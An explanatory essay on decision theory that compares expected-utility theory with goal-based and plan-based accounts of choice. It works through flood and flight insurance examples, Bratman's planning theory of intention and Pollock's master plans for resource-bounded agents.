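# Expected Utility and Context-Dependent Goals and Plans in Learning Agents

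## Expected utility, goals, plans and learning

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should combine when it chooses between options whose outcomes are uncertain. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The orthodox theory, expected-utility theory, took shape between the 1920s and the 1950s. Its central rule is that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where the agent's own desires determine what is valuable. The theory represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities and its desires as utilities.

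Everyday talk about action also includes goals and plans. A goal that matters a great deal in one setting may not matter at all in another. People make plans, keep to them, and get better at carrying them out with practice. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether expected-utility theory leaves something out by not treating goals and plans separately, or already covers them under other names. The answer affects what it means for an agent to choose well and to learn.

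### Acts, states and outcomes

Most presentations begin with a table that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published his theory in 1954. The rows are the acts open to the agent. The columns are states of the world, which the agent does not control and is uncertain about. Exactly one of these states is actual. Each cell gives the outcome of that act in that state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean without knowing whether her boat is seaworthy. The numbers in brackets are utilities.

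| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | Life on a boat, no storm damage (200) | Life on a boat, storm damage (20) |
| Stay in home town | Life as usual (100) | Life as usual (100) |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states, of each state's probability times the utility of what the act would bring about in it:

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + … + p(Sₙ) × u(Oₙ)

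Here A is the act, S₁ to Sₙ are the states, and O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of A in those states. If the sailor thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has an expected utility of 100, so she should live on the boat. The right choice depends on her beliefs as well as her desires. If her utilities were the same but she thought the chance of the boat being seaworthy was below four ninths, she should stay at home.

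The table works only if the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Much of the later argument about goals stems from this freedom to describe outcomes more finely.

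### What the axioms establish

The utilities 200, 20 and 100 in the boat example are arbitrary. But in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The derivation works if the preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

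The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent whose strict preferences ran in a circle would pay to trade around the circle and end up with what it started with, but less money.

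Continuity requires that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, some probabilistic mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. No outcome is therefore so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. For example, people cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill despite a small risk of death, even though accepting any chance of death for ten dollars sounds wrong.

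Independence is the condition that if an agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known problem with it. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will be drawn at random. Many people prefer $2,400 whatever the ticket to an option that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The switch violates independence because the change was the same in both options, although plenty of people see nothing irrational in it.

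Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how to measure utility with three holidays, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in rising order of preference. If a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is therefore 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the preferences fix everything else. Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences as well.

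This theorem is about what numbers can describe. It doesn't determine what the agent ought to want or imply that the agent does any arithmetic.

### Where goals and plans would go

The four axioms and the formula contain no term for a goal or a plan, though theorists use such words when they explain the theory. Thoma notes that many read it as an account of taking the right means to one's ends, whatever those ends are, but the ends enter the calculation only as utilities. Tarsney (2025) states this convention explicitly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where a utility function over final outcomes describes the agent's final goals, the things it values for their own sake.

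Theorists represent a course of action that extends over time as a tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and outcomes at the tips. A strategy specifies in advance what to do in every situation that could arise, including those the agent will probably never meet. Every strategy amounts to a lottery over the outcomes, so the same formula applies. As Tarsney points out, an agent that maximizes expected utility ranks the branches ahead of it in a fixed order, whatever other options are available and whatever it chose in the past. For example, yesterday's decision to take the coast road matters today only if abandoning it would change the outcome. Some decision theorists defend "resolute" choice, which means sticking to the strategy that looked best at the start. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that if an agent cares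 about honouring its commitments, that concern belongs in its description of the outcomes, and if it does not care, sticking to the strategy can mean choosing against its own preferences.

Asking whether the theory misses something therefore requires definitions that do not already reduce goals to utilities. A goal is a result that an agent has adopted as a standard for judging its options. It may be all-or-nothing, like catching a train, or come in degrees, like saving money. Having a goal is weaker than having an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) considers a person who believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he will not do. He also sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. He can reasonably keep arriving on time as a goal, even if it would be odd for him to intend it.

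An agent has many goals, but only a few are active at any moment, meaning that they bear on the choice at hand. The context of a choice consists of the circumstances, including the available options, that can change which goals are active and how much each one matters. In *Decision Making*, Markman and Medin (2001) describe Joan, who is trying to quit smoking when friends who smoke invite her to a bar. How much going appeals to her depends on the strength of two goals, keeping her friendships and protecting her health.

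A plan is a partial course of action that the agent has settled on, with details left for later. Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, insist that this distinguishes a plan from a strategy. Someone who plans to buy insurance has not normally decided how to travel to the insurance agent's office; if the trip proves necessary, that is a new decision. Chess grandmasters make plans and improvise within them. They cannot choose strategies in the technical sense, because the game has too many branches for anyone to specify even one completely.

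A learning agent changes its beliefs or behaviour with experience. In the standard theory, learning changes the agent's probabilities but not its utilities. When the agent becomes certain of some fact, it adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on that fact. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. Many researchers in the field accept the "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising some total of such rewards. In both traditions, the agent's standard of success normally stays fixed while its beliefs or behaviour change.

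### A room for eighty dollars

Markman and Medin describe an example that they credit to the psychologist Lola Lopes. John has lost all his money in Las Vegas and needs $80 for a room that night. He may well prefer a 50% chance of $80 to a certain $60. The table gives the expected utility of each option, first with utility equal to the number of dollars, and then with a utility of 1 for reaching $80 and 0 for anything less.

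| | Gamble would win (0.5) | Gamble would lose (0.5) | Dollars count | Only reaching $80 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $80 | $0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Sure money | $60 | $60 | 60 | 0 |

If John cares only about dollars, he is making a mistake that costs him $20 on average. If he cares only about getting the room, the sure $60 is worthless to him and only the gamble could succeed. But the gamble can be the better choice even if $60 has some value to him. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever $80 is worth more than twice as much to John as $60, which is how Markman and Medin reconcile the choice with utility theory. Utilities of 0.1 for $60 and 1 for $80 would meet this condition and fit the usual assumption that more money is always better.

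Suppose John gets the same two offers a week later, with a bed already paid for, and takes the $60. No single assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices, because one requires $80 to have more than twice the utility of $60 and the other requires it to have at most twice. A defender of the theory will say that the real outcomes include John's circumstances, so "$60 and nowhere to sleep" and "$60 and a bed" are different outcomes, just as lemonade in hot weather differs from lemonade in the cold. A critic will say that the change in John's active goal explains both choices, and that the finer descriptions only record that change after the fact.

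### Three meanings of "accommodate"

Both of them could agree that expected utility accommodates John and still mean different things by it. The weakest claim is that the theory can represent his choices, and it plainly can, since there are some probabilities and utilities under which each choice maximises expected utility. But such a representation is easy to find if a theorist may describe outcomes as finely as he likes. Thoma gives the case of an agent who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, in violation of transitivity. Splitting a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" removes the cycle. Some philosophers therefore want limits on which differences may count, for instance only those that it would be reasonable to care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises a further worry, that the probabilities and utilities a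 theorist derives in Savage's way need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

Guiding a choice is harder. It means telling an agent, before it acts, what it should do and why. Thoma separates this use of the theory from an onlooker's use of it to judge whether an act was rational, and she observes that a theory could serve the onlooker well and the agent badly. Whether expected-utility theory can guide an agent depends largely on what utilities are. If they measure how strongly John wants things, he can consult them at the casino table and work out what to do. Many decision theorists, however, treat utilities only as a convenient summary of preferences. In that case, John can use his utilities to check whether a new preference fits with his old ones, which is some help, but he cannot use them to learn why the room should matter more tonight than the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia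 of Philosophy concedes more generally that expected-utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for its preferences.

In the most demanding sense, the theory should determine what counts as improvement when an agent learns. Suppose John gets the two offers every evening for a hundred evenings and has always spent his money by the next. If he takes the sure $60 each time, he collects $6,000 and never gets a room. If he gambles each time, he collects about $4,000 and gets a room on about fifty nights. Anyone trying to teach John to choose better has to know whether to raise the amount he collects or the number of nights he gets a room. And if a friend offers him a sofa on the fortieth evening, the gambling that had been getting him a bed half the time now just loses him an average of $20 a night. A utility function that covered evenings with and without a sofa would determine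 the better choice on each, but John would have to learn to tell them apart as well as learn the odds.

There are four competing views on how much of this the standard theory can handle. Krantz and Kunreuther hold that people construct their choices from whichever goals the context makes active, so a table of plans against goals often describes a decision better than Savage's table does. Philosophers who follow Michael Bratman hold that plans are commitments, distinct from both beliefs and desires and subject to their own rational requirements. Defenders of expected utility reply that utilities already include goals and that, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues, plans and habits can be low-effort ways of maximising expected utility for an agent that attaches some value to keeping to them. Others hold that rationality is relative to the goal an agent has adopted, so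 John's gamble is rational if his goal is a room and irrational if his goal is money, and there is no answer to whether it is rational apart from any goal.

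## The view that choice starts from goals

Krantz and Kunreuther make the fullest case for the first of these views. Krantz, a psychologist, had co-written a standard work on how to measure utility from people's choices. Kunreuther had studied since the 1970s why people buy some kinds of insurance and refuse others. They propose that a theory of decisions should start with the goals a situation brings to mind, and then evaluate each available plan by how well it would serve those goals.

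They trace the disagreement back to Plato and Aristotle. Plato compared the wise person to a skilful weigher who puts every pleasure and pain, near or distant, into one balance. (The comparison comes from the *Protagoras*, though they credit it to the *Symposium*.) In modern theory, utility does the job of the balance. It measures every goal on a single scale, and trading one goal off against another is a way of getting a higher total. Maximising requires something like this scale, because any two numbers can be ranked, but arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether a plan that scores 3 for safety and 5 for cheapness is better than one that scores 5 and 3. Aristotle, on their reading, recognised many goods and thought that how these fit together should vary with the occasion.

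Krantz and Kunreuther's modern version of Aristotle's idea is constructed choice, which holds that people often have no preference before they face a decision and have to form one then. Psychologists developed this idea in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because people gave opposite answers when experimenters asked for the same preference in two ways. Someone insuring her home, for example, may want to avoid ruin, worry less, satisfy her mortgage lender and look prudent to her family. When she is paying bills, she thinks mostly about the lender and the premium, but when she is looking at her paintings, she thinks about how she would feel if she lost them. Krantz and Kunreuther would accept a utility function as at least a good approximation if her goals and their importance stayed the same throughout, but they disagree with the standard theory when goals shift.

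### Two tables for one decision

Suppose a household is deciding whether to buy the only flood policy available. The first table is in Savage's form, with events as the states of the world. The numbers in brackets are the yearly probabilities Krantz and Kunreuther assume.

| | No flood (0.85) | Flood, little damage (0.09) | Damaging flood (0.04) | Destructive flood (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | Premium; regret | Premium; minor hassle; feels justified | Premium; major hassle; feels justified | Premium; great hassle; feels justified |
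| Do not buy | No cost; feels justified | Small loss; minor hassle; relief | Large loss; major hassle; major regret | Catastrophic loss; great hassle; vast regret |

Without insurance the household also lives with some chronic anxiety in every column, and with acute anxiety whenever a flood comes.

In the second table, goals replace events. The cells contain decision weights, which measure how likely a plan is to achieve a goal, or how fully it would do so. Krantz and Kunreuther put the plans in the rows, but the table is easier to read with the plans in the columns.

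| Goal | Buy insurance | Do not buy | When the uninsured household achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel justified | 0.15 | 0.85 | No flood |
| Avoid even a small loss | 0 | 0.85 | No flood |
| Avoid a major loss | 1 | 0.94 | No flood or little damage (0.85 + 0.09) |
| Avoid a catastrophic loss | 1 | 0.98 | Anything but a destructive flood (0.85 + 0.09 + 0.04) |
| Avoid chronic anxiety | 1 | 0 | Never |
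| Avoid acute anxiety | Mostly | 0.85 | No flood |
| Avoid major regret | 1 | 0.94 | No flood or little damage |
| Avoid vast regret | 1 | 0.98 | Anything but a destructive flood |

The insured household cannot avoid a small loss because the premium is itself a small loss. The household feels justified only if a flood comes, which has a probability of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.15. "Mostly" means that insurance would calm the household during a flood but not remove all its fear.

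### When the second table adds something

Sometimes the second table only rearranges the first. Take the three financial goals, and let v₁ be the value of avoiding even a small loss, v₂ the value of avoiding a major one and v₃ the value of avoiding catastrophe. A year with no loss achieves all three goals, a small loss achieves the last two and a large loss achieves only the last. If these values simply add up, the expected utility of going without insurance is the same whether one adds by event (left) or by goal (right):

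0.85(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) + 0.09(v₂ + v₃) + 0.04v₃ = 0.85v₁ + 0.94v₂ + 0.98v₃

With illustrative values of 1, 10 and 100, both sides equal 108.25. Insurance is certain to achieve the last two goals and scores 110, so the household should buy it.

The equivalence fails if the values change with context. If we add two of the emotional goals, avoiding chronic anxiety and feeling justified, insurance gains the whole value of the first and loses 0.70 of the value of the second (0.85 − 0.15). Just after a flood, avoiding anxiety might be worth 10 and feeling justified 2, which puts insurance ahead by 1.75 + 10 − 1.4 = 10.35. After several dry years, the anxiety has faded and the premiums look wasted. The values might then be 1 and 8, which puts insurance behind by 2.85, although the premium and the chance of a flood have not changed. This is how Krantz and Kunreuther explain why many people buy flood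 insurance after a flood and cancel it a few years later. They expect people who care a great deal about avoiding catastrophe to keep their policies, and in this example, raising v₃ from 100 to 400 would keep insurance ahead by 3.15 even in the dry years.

A defender of expected utility can count these feelings as part of the outcomes, but this is harder when the options themselves change the goals. A diner at a new restaurant sees ostrich liver in garlic butter on the menu and wants it, though she had never thought of eating it. The menu may also make her care less about her diet, which changes how she ranks the dishes she already knew. The standard theory assumes a fixed ranking, so it does not allow for this change.

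There is also a practical argument for the second table. Filling in the first one means putting a number on a bundle such as a large loss, months of anxiety, a lot of paperwork and major regret. Krantz and Kunreuther think such questions would puzzle most people more than deciding whether to buy insurance. The second table needs a value for only one goal at a time. The hard part, deciding how much of one goal to give up for another, comes later, when the household chooses a rule for combining them.

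### Rules for choosing a plan

One possible rule is to multiply each goal's value by its decision weight and add the results, as in the flood example. Krantz and Kunreuther do not insist on this rule, because they think people use different rules on different occasions. Suppose policy A is one step better than policy B at preventing catastrophe and one step better at preventing regret over modest losses, but B is two steps better on price. Someone who counts how many goals favor each policy chooses A, two to one. Someone who gives disproportionate weight to large differences may choose B. If she cubes each difference, for example, price counts for 8 and the other two goals for 1 each. Either rule can produce circular preferences when there is a third policy. Another family of rules can handle many options at once, and these rules give a goal more importance when the plans differ greatly on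 it.

They suspect that people often use thresholds instead. For example, a city choosing a bridge design wants one that will very probably be safe, stay within budget, carry the traffic and last a long time. It rejects any design that falls short on any of these, and only then considers how the bridge will look.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed a related idea in the 1950s. He argued that people have too little time and computing power to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, and take the first option that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In the flood table, the three financial goals are aspiration levels, from avoiding catastrophe at the bottom to avoiding any loss at the top. The thresholds differ from Simon's standard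 because they apply to the chance of achieving a goal and may leave several plans to choose from.

A threshold could explain why so many people go without flood insurance. If a household is content with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and going uninsured gives it a 98% chance, then going uninsured is acceptable and the household can choose based on price. Krantz and Kunreuther cite an experiment in which people faced a 1% chance of losing a small sum. More than a quarter would pay nothing for insurance, while about a fifth would pay at least four times the expected loss. One would expect this split if a 99% chance of avoiding the loss was good enough for some people but not for others. The rule has an obvious weakness as a way to make decisions, because once a plan meets the threshold, it makes no difference whether the remaining 2% chance is of losing a garage or losing everything.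 Krantz and Kunreuther think that people's thresholds for natural disasters may be too low.

### How well goals explain insurance

Expected-utility theory has a familiar explanation of insurance. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, people will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a large one. Krantz and Kunreuther test this on a household with $300,000 whose utility for assets of A dollars is 1 − e^(−A/100,000). The most it would pay to insure against a loss of L dollars with probability p is

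Q = 100,000 × ln(1 + p(e^(L/100,000) − 1))

For a $200,000 house with a 1-in-400 chance of destruction each year, the expected loss is $500 and Q is about $1,585, so the household would pay a premium of $1,000. For a $100,000 house, the expected loss is $250 and Q is about $429. The premium at the same rate would be $500, so the household should go uninsured even though a fire could cost it a third of its wealth. Real households routinely insure against much smaller losses.

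The mismatch is worse for deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. With a 1-in-20 chance of a $1,000 loss, the same household should pay only about 24 cents more than the expected $50 to remove a $1,000 deductible. Schwarcz (2010), in *Insurance Demand Anomalies and Regulation*, cites evidence that most customers choose a $500 deductible over a $1,000 one and pay about four times the expected value of the extra cover.

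Prospect theory, the best-known psychological alternative, also has trouble explaining why people buy insurance. It holds that people judge gains and losses relative to their current position and give small probabilities too much weight. With its usual parameters, people would refuse to pay a premium of twice the expected loss to insure against any loss with a probability above about 2.6%, however large the loss. Insurers commonly charge that much. But Krantz and Kunreuther acknowledge that a version in which people do not experience the premium as a loss does considerably better.

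These calculations are strong evidence that wealth alone doesn't explain why people buy insurance, but much weaker evidence that buyers are sensibly pursuing other goals. Schwarcz compares two explanations, one that buyers make mistakes and another that the classical theory omits some of what insurance does for them. He finds strong support for the first, but accepts that some people sensibly use insurance to manage anxiety and regret.

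Some of the choices do look like mistakes even after the extra goals are counted. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that a policy's description led people to break basic laws of probability and value. People would pay more than twice as much for flight insurance against "terrorism" and "mechanical failure" as for insurance against death for "any reason". The word "terrorism" may well make reducing anxiety a more active goal, but a policy that covers every cause serves that goal at least as well. Most people also preferred a $1,600 disability policy with a $600 refund for making no claim over a $1,000 policy with a $600 deductible. The $1,000 policy never costs more overall, and its buyer can earn interest on the $600 in the meantime.

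The two-vase case is less clear. In *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions*, Hsee and Kunreuther (2000) asked people to imagine shipping two vases in one box, so that either both would break or neither would. Each vase had cost $200, and people could insure only one. Insurance cost $12 for the vase they loved and $10 for the other, with the same payout, yet 63.5% chose to insure the one they loved. Consolation is a plausible goal here, though the cheaper policy would have paid the same amount after the same accident.

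If researchers infer people's goals from their purchases, those purchases cannot also be evidence that goals explain them. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, avoided this problem by asking Dutch homeowners separately about their feelings. They offered 1,041 people insurance against a €60,000 flood loss at nine probabilities, starting at 1 in 10,000. People who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, were willing to pay at lower probabilities, as the goal account implies. But these feelings explained only about 2% of the variation, or 4% after the researchers excluded people who had offered less for a larger risk. The results also fit poorly with the threshold explanation. Among the 982 people who would pay something for at least one of the risks, 79.7% would do so even at 1 in 10,000. They might not pay the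 market price, but few of them seem to have dismissed small risks altogether.

Kunreuther's later work casts some doubt on the explanation of cancelled policies. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making for Rare Events*, had Florida adults play a ten-round game in which a hurricane had a 4% chance of causing $50,000 of damage in each round. They told the players that this chance would not change. Many uninsured players who suffered a loss and felt unhappy about it then bought insurance, which fits the idea that a loss makes regret or anxiety matter more. But insured players who suffered no loss rarely dropped their cover, and 63% of players behaved consistently with expected utility. Someone with steady goals would behave the same way, so that figure does not help decide between the two theories. Ten rounds may also be too short for anxiety to fade as it does over several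 years. People who cancel real policies may instead have come to think a flood is less likely. Krantz and Kunreuther reply that most people who cancel say the risk is about the same, but they concede that the explanations are hard to separate.

### Flight insurance and the question of advice

Krantz and Kunreuther give a price of $25 to $50 for $500,000 of life cover on a single flight. A general accident policy that pays the same amount for a death on any flight, train or bus, and covers much else, costs about $12 a month. Flight insurance is therefore a poor financial purchase. But a nervous traveller at the airport wants to calm down, and may also want to show her family that she cares about them. A policy might do more for her than a drink at the bar. Krantz and Kunreuther doubt that many people would buy the same policy in a grocery store, where they would hardly think of those goals.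 The purchase made sense given the traveller's goals at the airport, but she may regret it a week later when she compares policies at home, because it was a waste of money given the goals active there.

Krantz and Kunreuther argue that the traveller who spends $25 on peace of mind formed that desire while deciding, and that the way she formed it is open to criticism. Economists do not usually criticise tastes, so they would no more object to her purchase than to someone spending $500 on a bottle of wine. Krantz and Kunreuther also reject the common view that expected utility is the standard for how people should choose, while constructed choice only describes how they fall short of it. Under expected utility, an agent should satisfy her preferences, but they think she sometimes has none until she has decided. They regard expected utility as an excellent tool for forming preferences in some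 situations, but no more than that. They want principles of good choice to come from a process like the one the philosopher John Rawls used for justice, in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

Most of Krantz and Kunreuther's practical advice is about looking at a choice in more than one setting. Suppose a homeowner pays $80 a year to lower her deductible from $500 to $250, and can expect one claim every 25 years. She is paying less than $2 a week for peace of mind, or $800 over ten years. She would need at least three claims in that time to come close to breaking even. Krantz and Kunreuther put the chance of that at about 1 in 100,000, but their own claim rate implies about 6 in 1,000. The lower deductible is still a bad bet financially, and she may well change her mind when she sees the ten-year figure.

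Krantz and Kunreuther recommend the ten-year view over the weekly one largely because it leads to better financial decisions, which gives one goal a special status that their theory does not explain. They also want to help people avoid decisions that they would regret in most contexts. But the traveller's kitchen is not a better place than an airport to judge what relief from fear is worth just because she spends many more hours there. They also don't always recommend the better financial choice. In another of their examples, a couple renting a car can pay $2 a day to avoid a possible $1,000 charge. The insurance is a bad bet, but the husband will worry throughout the holiday without it, and Krantz and Kunreuther think his wife will reasonably decide to pay.

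Their model offers the traveller some guidance in the form of good questions, such as whether she would want this policy anywhere else and whether a cheaper one would calm her just as well. But it offers none for the case where she asks them and still wants different things at the airport and at home. The decision rules have the same problem. Voting by goals favours policy A and cubing the differences favours policy B, and Krantz and Kunreuther do not say which rule she ought to use.

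### Goals in other formal theories

Researchers in other fields have built goals into models that can be fitted to data. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (Hawkins and Armantalab, 2026) describes several for transport. Standard models assume that a commuter who drives on some days and takes the bus on others is responding to factors the researcher has not observed. One goal-based model assumes instead that she wants both to take the best option and to have some variety, and cannot fully achieve both. In some studies, goal-based models have predicted choices more accurately than standard ones. Hawkins and Armantalab value them mainly for showing how a policy might change behaviour, for instance by making environmental goals active when people choose how to travel.

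Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, give a more general mathematical treatment. In the standard theory, the agent ranks outcomes and picks an action that leads to the best one. They define a goal as a rule that takes in the whole relation between actions and outcomes, which they call the context. Maximising utility is one such rule. Another would suit a voter who wants only to back the winner, whoever that is. Her goal is definite even though she has no fixed ranking of the candidates. This shows that context-dependent goals can be defined mathematically, but the framework allows so many goals that it cannot by itself predict which one a person will have.

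The theorist Glenn Shafer also argued that a theory of constructed decisions should be based on goals instead of utilities. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, he treated a goal as the set of possibilities in which the agent achieves it. The financial goals in the flood example are nested, because any year without a loss is also a year without a major loss. New information may make the most ambitious of them unachievable, but it cannot make them conflict. Other goals can come into conflict. Suppose someone wants her house to have a river view and never to flood, and then learns that every house in town with a river view floods. She now has to decide which goal to give up, although she has only learned a fact about the town.

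## The view that plans are commitments

In Krantz and Kunreuther's theory, people use goals to choose between plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman asked what changes once someone has chosen one. His planning theory of intention, published in 1987, treats an intention as a state of mind distinct from both beliefs and desires, and a plan as a structured set of intentions about the future. If Bratman is right, a theory that describes agents only by their probabilities and utilities leaves out part of how they reason.

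### Intentions, beliefs and desires

Bratman defines intentions by their function. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, summarises how they differ from desires. Desires change often, but people tend to stick to their intentions. People can also rationally want incompatible things, such as spending this evening at a concert in Paris and at a cinema in Amsterdam, but they cannot rationally intend both. If someone intends to go to the concert and nothing changes, she will go, whereas a desire to go is only one consideration among others.

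*Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) discusses an example of Bratman's that separates intentions from beliefs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory next to a school, and knows that the children will die. Both believe that they will kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to. If the children were moved far away, Terror Bomber would change his plan, but Strategic Bomber would not. A person can also intend something without being sure of doing it. For example, a forgetful cyclist can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while suspecting that he will ride straight past.

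Some philosophers reply that an intention, though not a single desire, is still made up of beliefs and desires. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani thinks this hardly matters to someone designing an agent. If intentions and ordinary desires have different functions, the designer has reason to treat them separately, whatever intentions are made of.

### What a plan does

Bratman worked out such a design with two researchers in artificial intelligence. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) consider an agent who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon. She no longer has to weigh everything she could do with her afternoon, but she does have to work out how to get to the meeting on time. She can ignore options that would make her miss it, and when she plans the rest of her day, she can normally assume that she will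 be there.

Her plans can do this only if they meet certain standards. They have to be consistent, meaning that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but consistent with a plan just to buy the book, because she could use a credit card. Her plans also have to be means-end coherent, meaning that she can leave the details for later but has to fill them in by the time she needs them. If she intends to read a certain book today, at some point she has to decide whether to borrow or buy it. Finally, her plans should be stable, meaning that she does not reconsider them without good reason.

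Bratman and colleagues defend these standards by pointing out that thinking takes time. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best available action at every moment, but the world would often change before a real agent finished doing so. Stable plans reduce the number of questions a real agent has to consider. Because it cannot foresee everything, it also has reason to leave the details of later actions open.

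In their design, a filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, so it may let through some options that conflict with the plans and block others that do not. A separate mechanism, the filter override, detects problems or opportunities important enough to consider even though they conflict with a plan. When it detects one, the agent compares the new option with what she had intended, and may still decide to keep her plan. If the override is too sensitive, her plans save her little thought, and if it is not sensitive enough, she will miss options she would have chosen had she considered them.

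### Why plans are hard to rank

Another philosopher, John Pollock, drew a more radical conclusion from the same limits. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he argued that agents must often choose actions in groups, and that looking for the best plan is the wrong aim. *Against Optimality* gives the example of an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit, but carrying them together might damage the springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 100 and the silver 60, each trip costs 10, and overloading the truck causes an average of 30 in damage.

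| Option | Value delivered | Cost of trips | Expected damage | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Silver only | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Both in one trip | 160 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Gold, then silver | 160 | 20 | 0 | 140 |

An agent that compares single trips will overload the truck. Taking the gold alone makes sense only as part of a plan to come back for the silver. But a defender of expected utility can reply that an agent that looks ahead assigns a value of 140 to taking the gold first, because it expects to fetch the silver afterwards. The example therefore refutes only a version of the theory that evaluates each act without considering what the agent will do next.

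Pollock's argument against ranking whole plans is harder to answer. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivery is worth 10 at the nearer office and 8 at the farther one. If recharging its battery is worth 5, going to the farther office and then recharging is worth 13, which is more than going to the nearer office alone. Adding recharging to the nearer-office plan raises its value to 15, but adding another errand to the farther-office plan could raise that plan's value above 15. Almost any plan of limited scope can be beaten in this way, so a rule that the robot may adopt a plan only if no other plan has a higher expected value would leave it with none. Forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands would not help, because the best plan for the truck combines them.

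The rivalry would end if every plan covered the rest of the agent's existence, because there would be nothing left to add. Pollock calls such plans universal plans and argues that no realistic agent could make one. Even an agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations, more than the estimated number of particles in the universe.

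People can often find the best plan without considering all these situations. In one of Pollock's puzzles, 300 blocks sit on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm always removes a clean block but has only a 10% chance of removing a greasy one. The player gets 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan was to press each button once and never look. An untried button earns an average of 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. Pressing it again after a failure earns an average of only $8, and there are enough untried buttons to fill every turn. The player doesn't have to work out what to do in the vast number of situations that this plan never leads to.

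### Judging a change to the whole set of plans

Pollock's solution is to evaluate a new plan by its effect on all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. He calls these the master plan. It is much smaller than a universal plan because it covers only the circumstances that the agent has planned for. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan with 300 instructions. If M is the master plan, C is a proposed change and MΔC is the master plan after the change, the marginal expected value of C is

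MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

Pollock's rule is that changing a plan is rational if and only if the change increases expected value. Suppose the truck's owner has already decided to carry both loads together. Replacing that plan with the gold trip alone changes the expected value by 90 − 120 = −30, and replacing it with the silver trip alone changes it by −70. Replacing it with two separate trips changes it by 140 − 120 = +20. The owner should therefore make that last change, but would never find it by considering one new trip at a time.

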